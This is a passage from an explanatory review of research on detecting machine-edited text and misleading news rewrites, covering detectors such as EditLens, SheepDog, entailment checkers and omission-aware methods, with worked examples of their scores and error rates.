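To train EditLens, the researchers took reviews, news articles and other texts that people wrote before large language models became widely available. They had three commercial models edit the texts, using 303 instructions that ranged from correcting mistakes to substantial rewriting. They then measured how far each edited version was from its original and trained EditLens to predict that distance from the edited version alone, so users don't need the source text.

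EditLens was 94.0% accurate at separating human text from text that a machine had written or edited. On the same texts, Fast-DetectGPT was 69.1% accurate and Binoculars was 68.6% accurate. Three of EditLens's four authors work for Pangram, which sells detectors, so a test by other researchers is useful.

Shan and colleagues had three open models make 273,420 edited versions of human texts. The better of two versions of EditLens caught 91% of the edited texts at a false positive rate of 5%. The editing instructions came from Thai and colleagues' project, which may have given EditLens an advantage. The result also isn't directly comparable with ARB's, because ARB used a stricter threshold and different texts. Still, it suggests that detectors can find much of this editing if their developers train them to look for it.

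The same study helps explain why older detectors miss machine-edited text. Machine-written texts had a more varied vocabulary than human ones and used words more evenly. Editing made the vocabulary only slightly more varied and made word use less even, so edited text was not simply halfway between human and machine writing. The small classifier with 14 measurements separated human from machine-written text with an AUROC of 0.97, but human from edited text with an AUROC of only 0.80.

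A newer method tries to locate the edits. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, estimate for each word whether a machine edited it and how large the change was. They summarise a text as

S = Q × M

where Q is the share of words affected, M is the average size of the changes to those words, and S is the overall amount of editing. If a machine lightly changed 60% of the words, with an average size of 0.2, S is 0.12. If it changed 15% of the words much more heavily, with an average size of 0.8, S is also 0.12. Keeping Q and M separate distinguishes general polishing from the rewriting of a few passages.

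MixDetect was fairly good at finding edited words, with an AUROC of 0.885. Its estimates of the size of individual changes were less accurate, correlating at 0.38 with the reference values. A fact-checker without the source could use MixDetect's output to decide which passages to examine first.

The amount of editing doesn't reliably show how much the meaning changed. Deleting "no" from "Inspectors found no cracks in the bridge" reverses the meaning but adds no word for a detector to flag. Bao and colleagues couldn't label deletions in training because a deleted word has no position in the edited text. One of the two distance measures behind EditLens also treats a text as unchanged if the editor only removed parts of it.

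Detectors of machine-written text have a serious gap when the aim is to catch misleading omissions. An operator could have a model choose which sentences to cut from an article and leave the rest unchanged. Every remaining word would be the reporter's, so a detector would be right to classify the wording as human-written. A faithful paraphrase of the whole article, meanwhile, could be flagged as machine-written.

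### When honest writers use the same tools

News organisations used automated writing long before ChatGPT. By 2019 Bloomberg was producing nearly a third of its articles with help from a system called Cyborg, and other outlets used similar software for subjects such as minor league baseball and earthquakes.

In one of the first large counts of machine-written news, Hanley and Durumeric trained a classifier on the output of 19 models and ran it on 15.46 million articles from 3,074 websites. Between January 2022 and May 2023, the share that it classified as machine-written rose from 0.88% to 1.39% on mainstream sites and from 0.39% to 2.22% on sites that other researchers had labelled unreliable. After ChatGPT's release, the share rose markedly on unreliable sites and small mainstream ones, but not on large mainstream sites.

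The researchers had tested their classifier at a false positive rate of 1%, so many of the flagged articles could be human-written. The growth in flagged articles is therefore better evidence than the level at any one time. The researchers also counted only articles that a machine had written largely or completely, so they probably missed many human articles that a machine had reworded.

Machine involvement in writing has since become common. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that by August 2026 about 24% of crawlable webpages contained machine-written or machine-edited text. They also cite an audit of 186,000 articles from American newspapers, which detected AI use in roughly 9% of those published in summer 2025. The source text for a deceptive rewrite may therefore already contain machine wording.

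Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI in only 10% of English-language pages from July 2026. That figure is the share that one detector flagged, whereas Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detectors' errors, which probably explains part of the difference. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in 35% of pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release.

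Visokay and colleagues found the highest share, 27.5%, on the sites that important sites link to least, compared with 11.6% on the most central ones. Most imitation news sites probably belong to the first group. If so, a positive result is weaker evidence of misuse for them than for a major institution's site, because many harmless sites in that group would also test positive.

Suppose a platform checks 10,000 articles. A machine rewrote 1,000 of them, and 50 of those are deceptive. The platform's detector flags 90% of the rewritten articles and wrongly flags 1% of the others. That false positive rate is realistic for a good detector, since the Pew Research Center found that an open version of EditLens flagged around 1% of pages from before ChatGPT.

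The detector flags 900 of the 1,000 machine-rewritten articles and 90 of the 9,000 others, or 990 in all. If deceptive rewrites are as easy to detect as honest ones, about 45 of the flagged articles, or 4.5%, are deceptive. A detector that flagged every machine-rewritten article and no others would raise the share only to 5%.

Knowing that a machine rewrote an article is therefore weak evidence that it is deceptive, but flagging can still narrow a search. Checking the 990 flagged articles would find about 45 of the 50 deceptive rewrites, with much less work than checking all 10,000.

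Even this benefit depends on the detector and on how many people use AI. With Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate for rewritten human text in ARB, the platform would flag 398 articles, including only about 15 of the 50 deceptive ones. If the detector kept its 90% detection rate but honest use grew until machines had rewritten 5,000 of the articles, about 1% of the 4,550 flagged articles would be deceptive.

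Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, estimated that about 35% of new websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. They found no significant link between the amount of AI text in a month's sample of websites and the rate of false statements (p = 0.27).

This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* reports that the accuracy check covered only about 250 websites and counted as errors only claims that annotators could clearly refute. A true but misleading rewrite would not have counted.

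## Detecting falsehood from writing style

Other detectors use an article's wording to predict whether it is true, regardless of who or what wrote it. The idea comes from research on lying. People often write differently when they deceive, and *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier work that identified deceptive text by particular words, parts of speech and sentence structure. Unreliable outlets may also have a recognisable style, which *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (Wu, Guo and Hooi, 2023) describes as sensational and short on credible sources.

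Developers build these classifiers in much the same way as detectors of machine-written text, but they label the training articles real or fake. The usual measure of success is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged articles that really are fake) with recall (another name for the true positive rate):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Researchers often calculate F1 for the fake and the real articles separately and report the average. If there are equal numbers of each, random guessing scores about 0.5.

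Style was an unreliable guide to truth even when people wrote all the news. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) cites a 2018 study that distinguished extremely partisan articles from mainstream ones by style with an F1 of 0.78, but fake news from real news with an F1 of only 0.46.

### The first test on machine-written falsehoods

Schuster and colleagues argued that the signs of lying should largely disappear when a language model does the writing. A person's effort to hide a lie can show in the wording, but a model picks likely tokens in the same way whatever its user intends, so its false sentences should read much like its true ones. A classifier can learn to recognise a model's style, but this won't separate reporters from propagandists if both use the same model.

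To test the argument, they retrained the detector developed for Grover on examples of each kind of text it would have to judge. Without retraining, it did very badly.

One collection used CNN articles that came with questions and answers. The researchers removed the sentence containing the answer and had Grover write a new answer at the end of the article. They discarded the 29% of answers that made no sense and labelled the rest by hand, counting an answer as fake if any part of it was false. For example, one article reported that Argentina's president had called for dialogue over a grain tax, but Grover attributed the call to one of her opponents.

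The other collection is closer to a deceptive rewrite because it was made by altering true articles. The researchers deleted "not" or "no" from some places in *New York Times* articles and inserted the same number elsewhere, so that counting negations would not reveal the changes. They used GPT-2, a small language model, to help find places where a negation would sound natural. In a report on Betsy DeVos's confirmation hearing as US education secretary, one deletion changed the claim that she did not know the difference between two measures of school performance to the claim that she did.

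| What the detector had to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| True and false answers written by Grover | 71% |
| Real articles and copies with 2 changed negations | 53% |
| Real articles and copies with 6 changed negations | 65% |
| Real articles and copies with 10 changed negations | 65% |
| Human-written answers and answers written by Grover | 83% |
| Human-written articles and articles with one machine-written sentence | 95% |

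The detector was sensitive to small changes in style and could find a single machine-written sentence in a newspaper article, but it was much worse at judging truth. Its 71% accuracy may even overstate its ability, because longer answers had more chances to contain a mistake. A classifier that used only the length of the answer was right 56% of the time, and the detector's accuracy fell to 62% when the false answers were no longer than ten words.

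With ten negations changed, the detector caught 47% of the altered articles with 73% precision. These figures and its 65% accuracy imply a false positive rate of about 17%, so if such alterations were rare on a platform, nearly all the articles it flagged would be unaltered.

Schuster and colleagues also gave volunteers about 100 examples from each collection. One volunteer judged Grover's answers from the text alone and had an F1 of 0.68, slightly below the detector's 0.71. Another, who could look things up, reached 0.84. With only one person in each condition, the size of the difference is uncertain, but looking up the facts is an obvious advantage when the wording contains few clues.

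People scored an F1 of 0.74 on articles with two changed negations, which was better than the detector. However, the researchers had highlighted the negations for them. People recognised 91% of the real articles but only 59% of the altered ones. In 60% of the altered articles they missed, the added negation had changed the meaning. In the other 40% it hadn't, so the test may slightly understate how well both people and the detector can find reversals of meaning.

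### Rewording false news to hide it

Most later studies have looked at false news reworded to look respectable. Someone who distorts a true article may not need to change its style, because it already reads like real news.

Wu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite fake articles in the style of CNN and real ones in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid. All 13 detectors they tested did worse on the rewritten articles, with F1 falling by up to 0.38. RoBERTa, a language model that researchers often train as a classifier, lost only 0.03 on GossipCop, a collection of celebrity news. Its F1 fell by 0.30 on a collection whose fake articles were satire, hoaxes and propaganda, which have more distinctive styles.

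Plain paraphrasing impairs detection less. *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (Das and Dodge, 2025) compared 17 detectors on about 10,500 true and false items about COVID-19 and on paraphrases of them by GPT, Llama and PEGASUS. All 17 did worse on the paraphrases. F1 fell by 0.01 to 0.05 on GPT's versions and by 0.03 to 0.07 on PEGASUS's. But PEGASUS's versions were the least similar to the originals in meaning, so some of the drop may be due to changed content.

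Results on a second collection, of short political statements rated on a six-level scale of truthfulness, showed no consistent pattern. No detector had an F1 above 0.27 on any version of the collection, so there was little room for paraphrasing to lower the scores further.

Das and Dodge suggest that paraphrasing hides false news partly by changing its tone. They used LIME, a tool that estimates how much each word contributed to a classification, on an item that a detector had correctly flagged. Words such as "hoax" had counted towards the verdict of fake. Llama's paraphrase used phrases such as "essential tip", and the detector classified it as true. To measure the change in tone, they calculated

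S = (positive score − negative score of the original) − (positive score − negative score of the paraphrase)

In this example, S is (0.01 − 0.58) − (0.21 − 0.08) = −0.70, and the minus sign means the paraphrase was more positive. Only about 7% of GPT's COVID-19 paraphrases shifted by more than 0.5 in either direction. The researchers didn't show that detectors failed more often on these items, so the explanation is tentative.

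### Changing only the tone

Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) tested tone more directly in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*. They had a language model rewrite real articles in a negative tone and fake ones in a positive tone, and told it not to change any facts. The table gives F1 scores before and after the rewriting on GossipCop and on PolitiFact, a smaller collection of political news. SheepDog is a detector that Wu and colleagues trained to ignore style.

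| Detector | PolitiFact, original | PolitiFact, new tone | GossipCop, original | GossipCop, new tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| SheepDog | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1, prompted | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5, prompted | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Fake news rewritten in a neutral tone fooled Llama more often than fake news rewritten in a positive or negative tone. Llama had correctly flagged 22 of the 45 fake PolitiFact articles. It classified 10 of those 22 as real after a neutral rewrite, 4 after a positive rewrite and 2 after a negative one. With real news, emotional rewrites caused more errors than neutral ones. Of the real articles Llama had classified correctly, it classified 13 as fake after a negative rewrite, 12 after a positive rewrite and 5 after a neutral one.

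An expert compared 30 of the rewrites with their originals. All ten neutral versions kept the facts, but three of the ten negative versions did not, mostly because the model had altered quotations. Asking for a negative tone therefore introduced errors despite an explicit instruction to preserve the facts. This makes the results in the table harder to interpret, because all the rewritten real articles there were negative. If some of them were no longer accurate, a detector was partly right to call them fake.

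### True news that looks machine-written

Style-based classifiers can also flag honest rewrites as fake. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) trained ten classifiers on human-written real news and on fake news from both people and ChatGPT. They then tested them on true stories, both as written by people and as paraphrased by ChatGPT. The larger version of RoBERTa classified 81% of the human-written true stories in GossipCop as real, but only 24% of the paraphrased ones. Even the best of the ten classified only 58% of the paraphrases as real.

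This is mostly because every machine-written article in the training data was fake, so the classifiers learned to treat machine wording as a sign of falsehood. When the researchers added paraphrased true news to the training data, RoBERTa's accuracy on such stories rose to 91%, and the share of human-written fake news it caught rose from 78% to 84%.

Reversing the training mix makes a classifier mistake machine-written fake news for real news. In a follow-up, *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023) trained a classifier on machine-paraphrased real news and human-written fake news. It caught only 4% of machine-written fakes, but caught 98% once machine-written articles made up a third of the fake news in training.

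Classifiers with this bias could do harm if platforms used them to remove posts. *CrisisFake* (2026) points out that disaster victims may use a language model to translate a message or correct its grammar. A filter that rejects machine-written posts could suppress their reports, as could a fake-news classifier that has learned to recognise machine wording.

More recent models are less easily misled by style, though they still reject some true news. Lai tested four models available in early 2026 on true GossipCop articles, giving them only the text. GPT-5.2 labeled 21% of the entertainment stories and 12% of the hard news as fake, while DeepSeek-V3.2 labeled 17.5% and 7% as fake. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash rarely made this mistake with either kind. Lai then had 50 of the entertainment stories rewritten in a more serious style. DeepSeek still rejected five of them, and GPT-5.2 rejected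 16, up from 11, a difference that could be chance. The models' stated reasons suggest that they often treated claims about private life as suspect because nobody could verify them, however serious the wording.

### Training a classifier to disregard style

SheepDog's training is designed to produce the same verdict on an article however someone words it:

1. For each training article, GPT-3.5 writes one version in a neutral or professional tone and another in a sensational or emotional one.
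2. The classifier judges all three versions.
3. The training penalises wrong verdicts on the original, and also any difference between the verdict on the original and the verdicts on the two rewrites.
4. A further penalty trains the classifier to predict reasons for distrusting an article, such as a lack of credible sources, which GPT-3.5 has identified in the fake ones.

On the collection of satire, hoaxes and propaganda, rewritten in misleading styles, this approach reached an F1 of 0.86, compared with 0.52 for ordinary RoBERTa. The gains on PolitiFact and GossipCop were only 0.05 and 0.03. Nearly all the benefit came from the rewritten versions. F1 on the first collection fell to 0.53 without them, but only to 0.85 without the reasons.

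Other studies have used different kinds of rewrites. *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection* (2024) describes an automatic search for the style instructions that fool a detector most, which are then used to generate its training examples. Tahmasebi and colleagues instead had a model rewrite every article to be neutral, both before training and before classification. Their detector, AdSent, had an F1 of 0.88 on neutral versions of the PolitiFact articles and about 0.78 on those from GossipCop. It also beat SheepDog on the imitations of news outlets that SheepDog's developers devised.

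SheepDog classified 93% of the true neutral GossipCop articles as fake, so training against one kind of rewriting may give little protection against another.

*Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a harsher test of how much classifiers depend on style. In the training articles, style was linked to truth; for example, the fake articles might be formal and the real ones informal. In the test articles, the researchers reversed the link. The average accuracy of BERT, an older language model trained as a classifier, fell from 78% to 9% across 16 collections of articles. Accuracy so far below 50% means BERT was judging almost entirely by tone.

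Two of the collections contain false statements that the researchers made by distorting true answers to questions. Reversing the link between style and truth cut a related classifier's accuracy from 98% to 14% on one collection and from 47% to zero on the other. A classifier can therefore learn to judge by style even when the false text is made from true material.

Wan and colleagues tried to remove the misleading cues by first having a model paraphrase, summarise or neutralise each text. The best of these methods brought BERT back to 59% when the cue was tone, but only to 40% when it was sentiment. These figures are a worst case, because real articles wouldn't reverse the link so completely.

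### How much of the 2019 objection remains

The newer methods make verdicts depend less on tone, and training on honest machine rewrites greatly reduces the bias against such rewrites. But neither makes it possible to identify the false version when the true and false versions have the same style.

Su, Cardie and Nakov found that classifiers trained only on human-written news could tell real articles from fake ones almost as well when ChatGPT had written them as when people had. This seems to contradict Schuster and colleagues, but ChatGPT had written its fake articles from the headlines and descriptions of existing fake stories, so the real and fake articles differed in subject and content. A *New York Times* article with two changed negations differs from the original in almost nothing except its claims. The classifiers also transferred poorly to other kinds of news. The larger RoBERTa's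 accuracy on human-written real articles was 52 percentage points lower on political news than on the celebrity news it was trained on.

Large language models can draw on general knowledge as well as style. Wan and colleagues found that reversing the style cues barely affected prompted versions of Llama and Mistral, although the two were right only 59% and 54% of the time before the reversal. General knowledge is enough to reject a claim that Thessaloniki is the capital of Greece, but not to tell whether 12 or 21 patients had headaches in a trial announced this morning. Consistent with this, *Beyond Belief* (2026) reports that three models rated credible news well above false claims from fact-checkers' archives, but were much worse at recognising newly written falsehoods. A model with a search tool could check the trial's figures, just as the volunteer looked things up, but it would be relying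 on evidence from outside the text.

Style can still help characterise a whole network, as it did with CopyCop's French articles, but an operator who knew this could ask the rewriting model for a calmer tone and more quotations.

Style-robust training may make deceptive rewrites harder to detect. SheepDog learns to give a sensational rewrite of a true article the same label as the original, on the assumption that rewriting preserves the truth. If the rewrite drops an important qualification, the training still rewards the classifier for labelling it real. AdSent's neutralising step removes loaded wording before classification, although that wording may be what misleads readers.

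Neither method addresses omission. The misleading summary of the drug trial leaves out the patients who had headaches without the drug. Its tone is already neutral, and even a perfect classifier of real and fake statements would label it real.

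## Checking a rewrite against its source

Someone who has the original article can look for the distortion itself. A comparison with the article reveals what the misleading summary of the drug trial left out, no matter how calm the wording is or who wrote it. A person or a program can make the comparison in four steps:

1. Find the article that the rewrite probably came from.
2. Split both texts into single facts.
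3. Test whether each statement in the rewrite follows from the source.
4. Test whether each fact in the source follows from the rewrite, and list those that don't.

### Finding the source and splitting the texts

A rewrite usually keeps the names, figures and quotations of its source, so these make good search terms. A program can also turn each article into a list of numbers and rank possible sources by cosine similarity:

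cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. Suppose the numbers count the words "bridge", "bolt" and "election". A rewrite with counts of 3, 2 and 0 has a similarity of 1 with a source whose counts are 6, 4 and 0, even though the source is twice as long. Its similarity with an election report whose counts are 0, 0 and 5 is 0.

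Real systems use longer lists and narrow the search by date. In *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues took their lists from the language model BERT and searched only articles from the few days before the item they were checking. The best match may still be the wrong article, because another outlet may have copied the same report earlier.

Splitting a text into facts is simple in principle. For example, "Headaches affected 12 of 200 patients given a new drug and 10 of 200 patients not given it" contains two facts, one about each group. But splitting discards the text's order and emphasis. "The bridge passed its inspection, though one bolt needs replacing" and "One bolt needs replacing, though the bridge passed its inspection" produce the same two facts, so comparing facts can't distinguish them. It will probably also miss a change of tone, such as one introduced by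 the phrase "drag on for three weeks".

The checker then asks a model an entailment question about each statement. In *ThinknCheck* (2026), the model is given a document and a claim and must decide whether the document entails the claim, "only using the facts in the document". It reasons briefly and then answers yes or no.

That restriction is important because a model may approve a true statement it learned in training even if the source doesn't contain it. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1-70B on claims about the climate. It judged 83% of them correctly without any evidence and 84% with it. A good score on well-known facts may therefore be weak evidence that a model compares two texts carefully.

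### Support and coverage

The answers to the entailment questions give two scores:

support = (statements in the rewrite that follow from the source) / (all statements in the rewrite)

coverage = (source facts that follow from the rewrite) / (all source facts)

Support falls when the rewrite changes or adds facts, and coverage falls when it omits facts from the source. The drug trial source has five facts, and the table gives the scores for three rewrites of it.

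| Rewrite | Support | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading: the three hospitals, and headaches in 12 of 200 patients given the drug | 2/2 = 1.0 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| Honest: headaches in 12 of 200 patients given the drug and 10 of 200 not given it | 2/2 = 1.0 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| Unsupported: "The drug gave 12 of 200 patients headaches" | 1/2 = 0.5 | 1/5 = 0.2 |

The last rewrite states that 12 of the 200 patients had headaches and that the drug caused them, but only the first statement follows from the source. The support score therefore detects the changed verb, but neither support nor coverage separates the misleading version from the honest one. Requiring more coverage would not help, because adding that the headaches passed within a day would raise the misleading version's coverage to 0.6, above the honest version's.

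The comparison needs a judgement of which omitted fact would change the reader's conclusion. If C is a conclusion that the rewrite R suggests, and f is an omitted fact, one way to express this is

impact(f) = | P(C | R) − P(C | R, f) |

where P(C | R) is how likely a reader thinks C is after reading R, and P(C | R, f) is how likely the reader thinks it is after also learning f. Suppose readers of the misleading version think there is a 70% chance that the drug causes headaches. Learning that 10 of 200 patients had headaches without the drug might lower this to 30%, an impact of 0.4. Learning that the headaches passed within a day might leave it at 70%, an impact of zero.

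Editors can't replace this judgement with a fixed list of important facts. The figure for patients who didn't take the drug matters only because the rewrite gives the figure for those who did, and a rewrite could harmlessly omit both. The effect of an omission also depends on the conclusion a reader draws. A reader worried about lasting harm would want to know that the headaches soon passed.

### How accurate the entailment checkers are

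The main public test of entailment checkers, LLM-AggreFact, has 29,320 claims from 11 collections, each with a paired document and a human label. It scores checkers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. Random guessing scores 50%.

Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report a balanced accuracy of 79.5% for their company's checker, which combines the answers of three models. The best other system on the public ranking in mid-November 2026, nimble-v4-max, had almost the same score. Results varied widely between collections, with GauntletScore's ranging from 60% to 91%.

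The collection most similar to news rewriting pairs full-length articles with multi-sentence summaries. GauntletScore reached 76% on it, while the six other systems with the highest overall averages reached only 64% to 68%. A publisher choosing a checker should look at its results on news as well as its overall average.

The average also doesn't show which mistakes a checker makes. Two of GauntletScore's three models, used alone, each accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. If a checker with these rates makes independent mistakes, the chance that it accepts every statement in an honest ten-statement rewrite is 0.89¹⁰, or about 31%, so it would wrongly flag at least one statement in about 69% of such rewrites. One flagged statement is a reason to reread that sentence, but only weak evidence that the article is distorted.

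Even a correct flag doesn't show intent to deceive, because ordinary summaries often contain unsupported statements that nobody asked for. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 ranking of how often models make things up when they summarise documents. The rates for the latest models from four leading companies ranged from 6.5% to 19.2%.

Checkers may also be less accurate on a text's most important claims. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on 1,913 claims from chatbot answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. The models checked these claims against web pages rather than a single source text, but a similar weakness would be serious when checking rewrites, since someone distorting an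 article has good reason to change its central facts.

Long documents cause further mistakes. Bernardelle and colleagues placed the evidence for a claim at different points in unrelated text. When the evidence was about 70% of the way through, Llama-3.1-70B judged 83% of one set of claims correctly in a text of 2,048 tokens, but only 64% in a text of 8,192 tokens. Checking each statement against a few relevant passages would avoid some of these mistakes, but could miss a qualification elsewhere in the article.

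### Posts that alter the articles they cite

On social media, the checker also has to separate distortion from opinion. *ManiTweet* (Huang, Chan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an article about a film directed by Jane Doe. A post that calls the film the best of the year only expresses an opinion, while one that calls it "a complete disaster" directed by John Smith also changes a fact.

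The researchers collected 3,636 tweets and paired each with a news article. ChatGPT wrote 3,116 of them, usually under instructions to comment on an article while replacing one name with another or inserting a new one. The researchers used these for training and development, and tested detectors on the other 520, which people had written. A detector had to decide whether a tweet altered the article, then find the altered words and the original words in the article.

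| Detector | F1 for deciding whether a tweet altered the article | Exact match for the altered words | Exact match for the original words |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.9 | 44.2% | 42.9% |
| Small trained model, helped by ChatGPT | 73.5 | 28.8% | 15.2% |
| ChatGPT with two examples | 65.3 | 1.0% | 12.5% |
| DocNLI, an entailment model | 62.3 | Not tested | Not tested |

In the best system, ChatGPT picked out the sentences that expressed opinions, and the small model used them to judge the tweet. ChatGPT's help raised the small model's F1 by less than one point. These models are old, and current ones would probably do much better.

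More than half of the test tweets altered the article they were about, because the researchers had used a model to find likely cases. In an ordinary feed, most tweets about news don't alter the article, so a larger share of the alarms would be false.

When Huang and colleagues ran their first detector on more than a million tweets, it found alteration more often if the article was untrustworthy or about politics. In the smaller test set, the altered sentences often contained the article's main story or its consequences, which makes the weakness that Niwa and colleagues found more worrying.

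### Comparing what two readers would conclude

ManiTweet covers changed and inserted facts. To detect omissions, Li and colleagues compared what a reader would conclude from a news preview with what a reader would conclude from the whole article. Their method works as follows:

1. A model reads only the headline and picture and describes what they suggest.
2. The model reads the article and describes what it supports.
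3. The model compares the two descriptions and decides whether the preview leaves out something that changes the nature of the event, its causes or its emotional tone.

This is close to estimating the impact of the omitted facts, except that all of them are judged together. The researchers labelled their collection this way, and human annotators confirmed the labels with more than 94% accuracy.

Most of the open models that the researchers then tested were too willing to accept a preview.

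| Model | Accuracy | Misleading previews caught | Other previews wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68% | 42% | 5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning version | 70% | 71% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86% | 76% | 4% |
| OMGuard (Qwen3-VL-8B with further training) | 86% | 88% | 16% |

The reasoning version of the small model caught many more misleading previews but treated minor gaps as serious. OMGuard, which the researchers trained to explain its judgements, matched the accuracy of a model almost 30 times its size.

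The two models are equally accurate partly because the test used equal numbers of misleading and other previews. If only 100 of 10,000 previews were misleading, OMGuard would catch 88 of them and wrongly flag 1,584 others, so about 5% of its alarms would be correct. The large Qwen model would catch 76 and wrongly flag 396, which raises that share to about 16%. A platform with few reviewers would probably prefer the Qwen model.

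A language model sorted the misleading previews in the test set by cause, and 67% of them lacked background or conditions. The drug-trial summary has the same kind of gap. Rewriting the headline corrected 88% of the cases where the fault was in the text, but only 46% of those where it was in the picture.

### Half-truths in political claims

Researchers studying political half-truths try to identify which omission makes a claim misleading. Most of this work uses verdicts from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site that rates claims on a six-level scale and takes missing context into account.

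*Beware of deception* (Singamsetty, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) describes an early detector that labelled claims true, half-true or false. Its input was each claim and the reasons PolitiFact's staff gave for their verdict. Its F1 was 0.72 with the full reasons and 0.82 with one or two sentences that an entailment model selected from them.

On 1,283 test claims, the detector confused true with false only twice, but confused true with half-true 127 times. This suggests that telling a complete statement from a misleadingly incomplete one is much harder than telling truth from falsehood. The detector also needed a person to find and describe the omission first, so it could not have assessed a new claim by itself.

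Tang, Wang and Tung (2025), in *The Missing Parts*, made the judgement of importance an explicit step. Their system, TRACER, starts with a claim and a set of evidence sentences, and then:

1. separates the evidence that the claim mentions from the evidence that it leaves out;
2. infers the conclusion that the claim is meant to suggest;
3. lists assumptions that this conclusion depends on;
4. asks, for each assumption, whether the conclusion would become less likely if the assumption were false;
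5. looks for omitted evidence that bears on the assumptions that matter, and reconsiders the verdict.

One of TRACER's examples is the claim that unemployment's fall to its lowest level in half a century shows that the government's policies are working. The figure is right, but the claim omits that most of the new jobs were part-time or gig work, and that job growth was strong in hospitality and retail. TRACER treats only the first omission as critical, because the second doesn't undermine the conclusion.

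The same steps should find the missing comparison in the drug trial. The suggested conclusion, that the drug causes headaches, assumes that headaches are less common without it. The figure of 10 in 200 undermines that assumption, while the number of hospitals is irrelevant to it.

Tang, Wang and Tung tested TRACER on 2,000 claims from 2020 to 2025. Adding it to an existing fact-checking method raised the share of half-truths caught from 38% to 67% and F1 for half-truths from 0.44 to 0.61. Precision was 55%, so almost half of the claims it labelled half-true belonged in another category. When the researchers left out the test of which assumptions matter, F1 for half-truths stayed about the same, but average F1 across all three categories fell from 0.66 to 0.62 because false alarms increased.

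These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier detector's 0.82. Singamsetty and colleagues counted "mostly true" claims as true, while Tang, Wang and Tung counted them as half-true. TRACER also did not receive PolitiFact's reasoning, although it received the evidence PolitiFact's staff had collected.

### Looking for the missing fact in other coverage

If the source is unavailable, other reports of the same event may contain what the rewrite left out. Wang and colleagues built a detector, OmiGraph, on this idea. It finds similar articles from the preceding days. A language model then compares their passages with those of the suspect article and suggests why that article might have left something out. A second model uses these suggestions and the text to classify the article as real or fake.

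OmiGraph raised the average F1 of a BERT classifier from 0.71 to 0.75 on English items and from 0.79 to 0.84 on Chinese ones. But the labels in both collections record only whether an item was real or fake, so the improvement doesn't measure how many misleading omissions the system found.

Another result casts some doubt on this explanation. The researchers replaced the real news coverage with context that a language model made up, guided by a list of common kinds of omission. F1 on the English items was still 0.74, so about three-quarters of the improvement remained without any related articles. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the language model's general knowledge or its ability to recognise suspicious writing.

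The researchers also used a language model to sort by type the omissions that OmiGraph identified in 500 articles from each collection. Fake news more often left out comparisons and the views of other people involved, while real news more often simplified complex issues. This fits the drug trial, where the missing fact is a comparison, but the finding depends on how accurately the model sorted the omissions.

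Li, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Causal Void*, had the model write out the missing fact. In their example, an article describes a violent crackdown on unarmed protesters. Other reports add that only two officers were on duty and that the protesters had tried to storm government buildings. On the same two collections, their detector's average F1 exceeded that of the best earlier omission-aware method by 2.6 and 2.8 percentage points. The written description of the missing fact is probably more useful than the small gain in F1, because an editor can check it.

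### Testing for one chosen fact

It can be hard to tell whether a summary includes a given fact, since the summary may express it in different words or only hint at it. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) changes the fact in the source and measures how this affects the probability of the summary. For example, it changes a report that nearly three quarters of primary schools performed well to say two thirds. A summary that mentions three quarters should then become less probable, while one that omits the figure should hardly be affected.

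They measure the effect as

change = L(S | X) − L(S | X′)

where X is the source, X′ is the source with the fact changed, and L is the average log-probability per token of the summary S. For example, if L falls from −1.20 to −1.45, the change is 0.25, and the summary probably includes the fact. If L falls only from −1.20 to −1.22, the summary probably omits it.

The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of summaries, with one summary in each pair including the chosen fact and the other omitting it. Averaging over several replacements for each fact gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, depending on which of four open models supplied the probabilities. An entailment model that judged whether the summary contained the fact reached 0.64.

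However, the method partly measures wording. With one replacement per fact, the AUROC was 0.71–0.78, but it fell to 0.59–0.62 when the researchers subtracted the effect of rewording the fact without changing its meaning. This is a serious weakness for checking rewrites, whose wording normally differs from the source's. Someone must also choose the fact to test, so the method can't identify which omissions matter.

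None of these methods needs access to the model that wrote the rewrite. Their other requirements differ.

| Method | Needs the source? | Needs other coverage or evidence? | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment checkers | Yes | No | None |
| ManiTweet detector | Yes | No | None |
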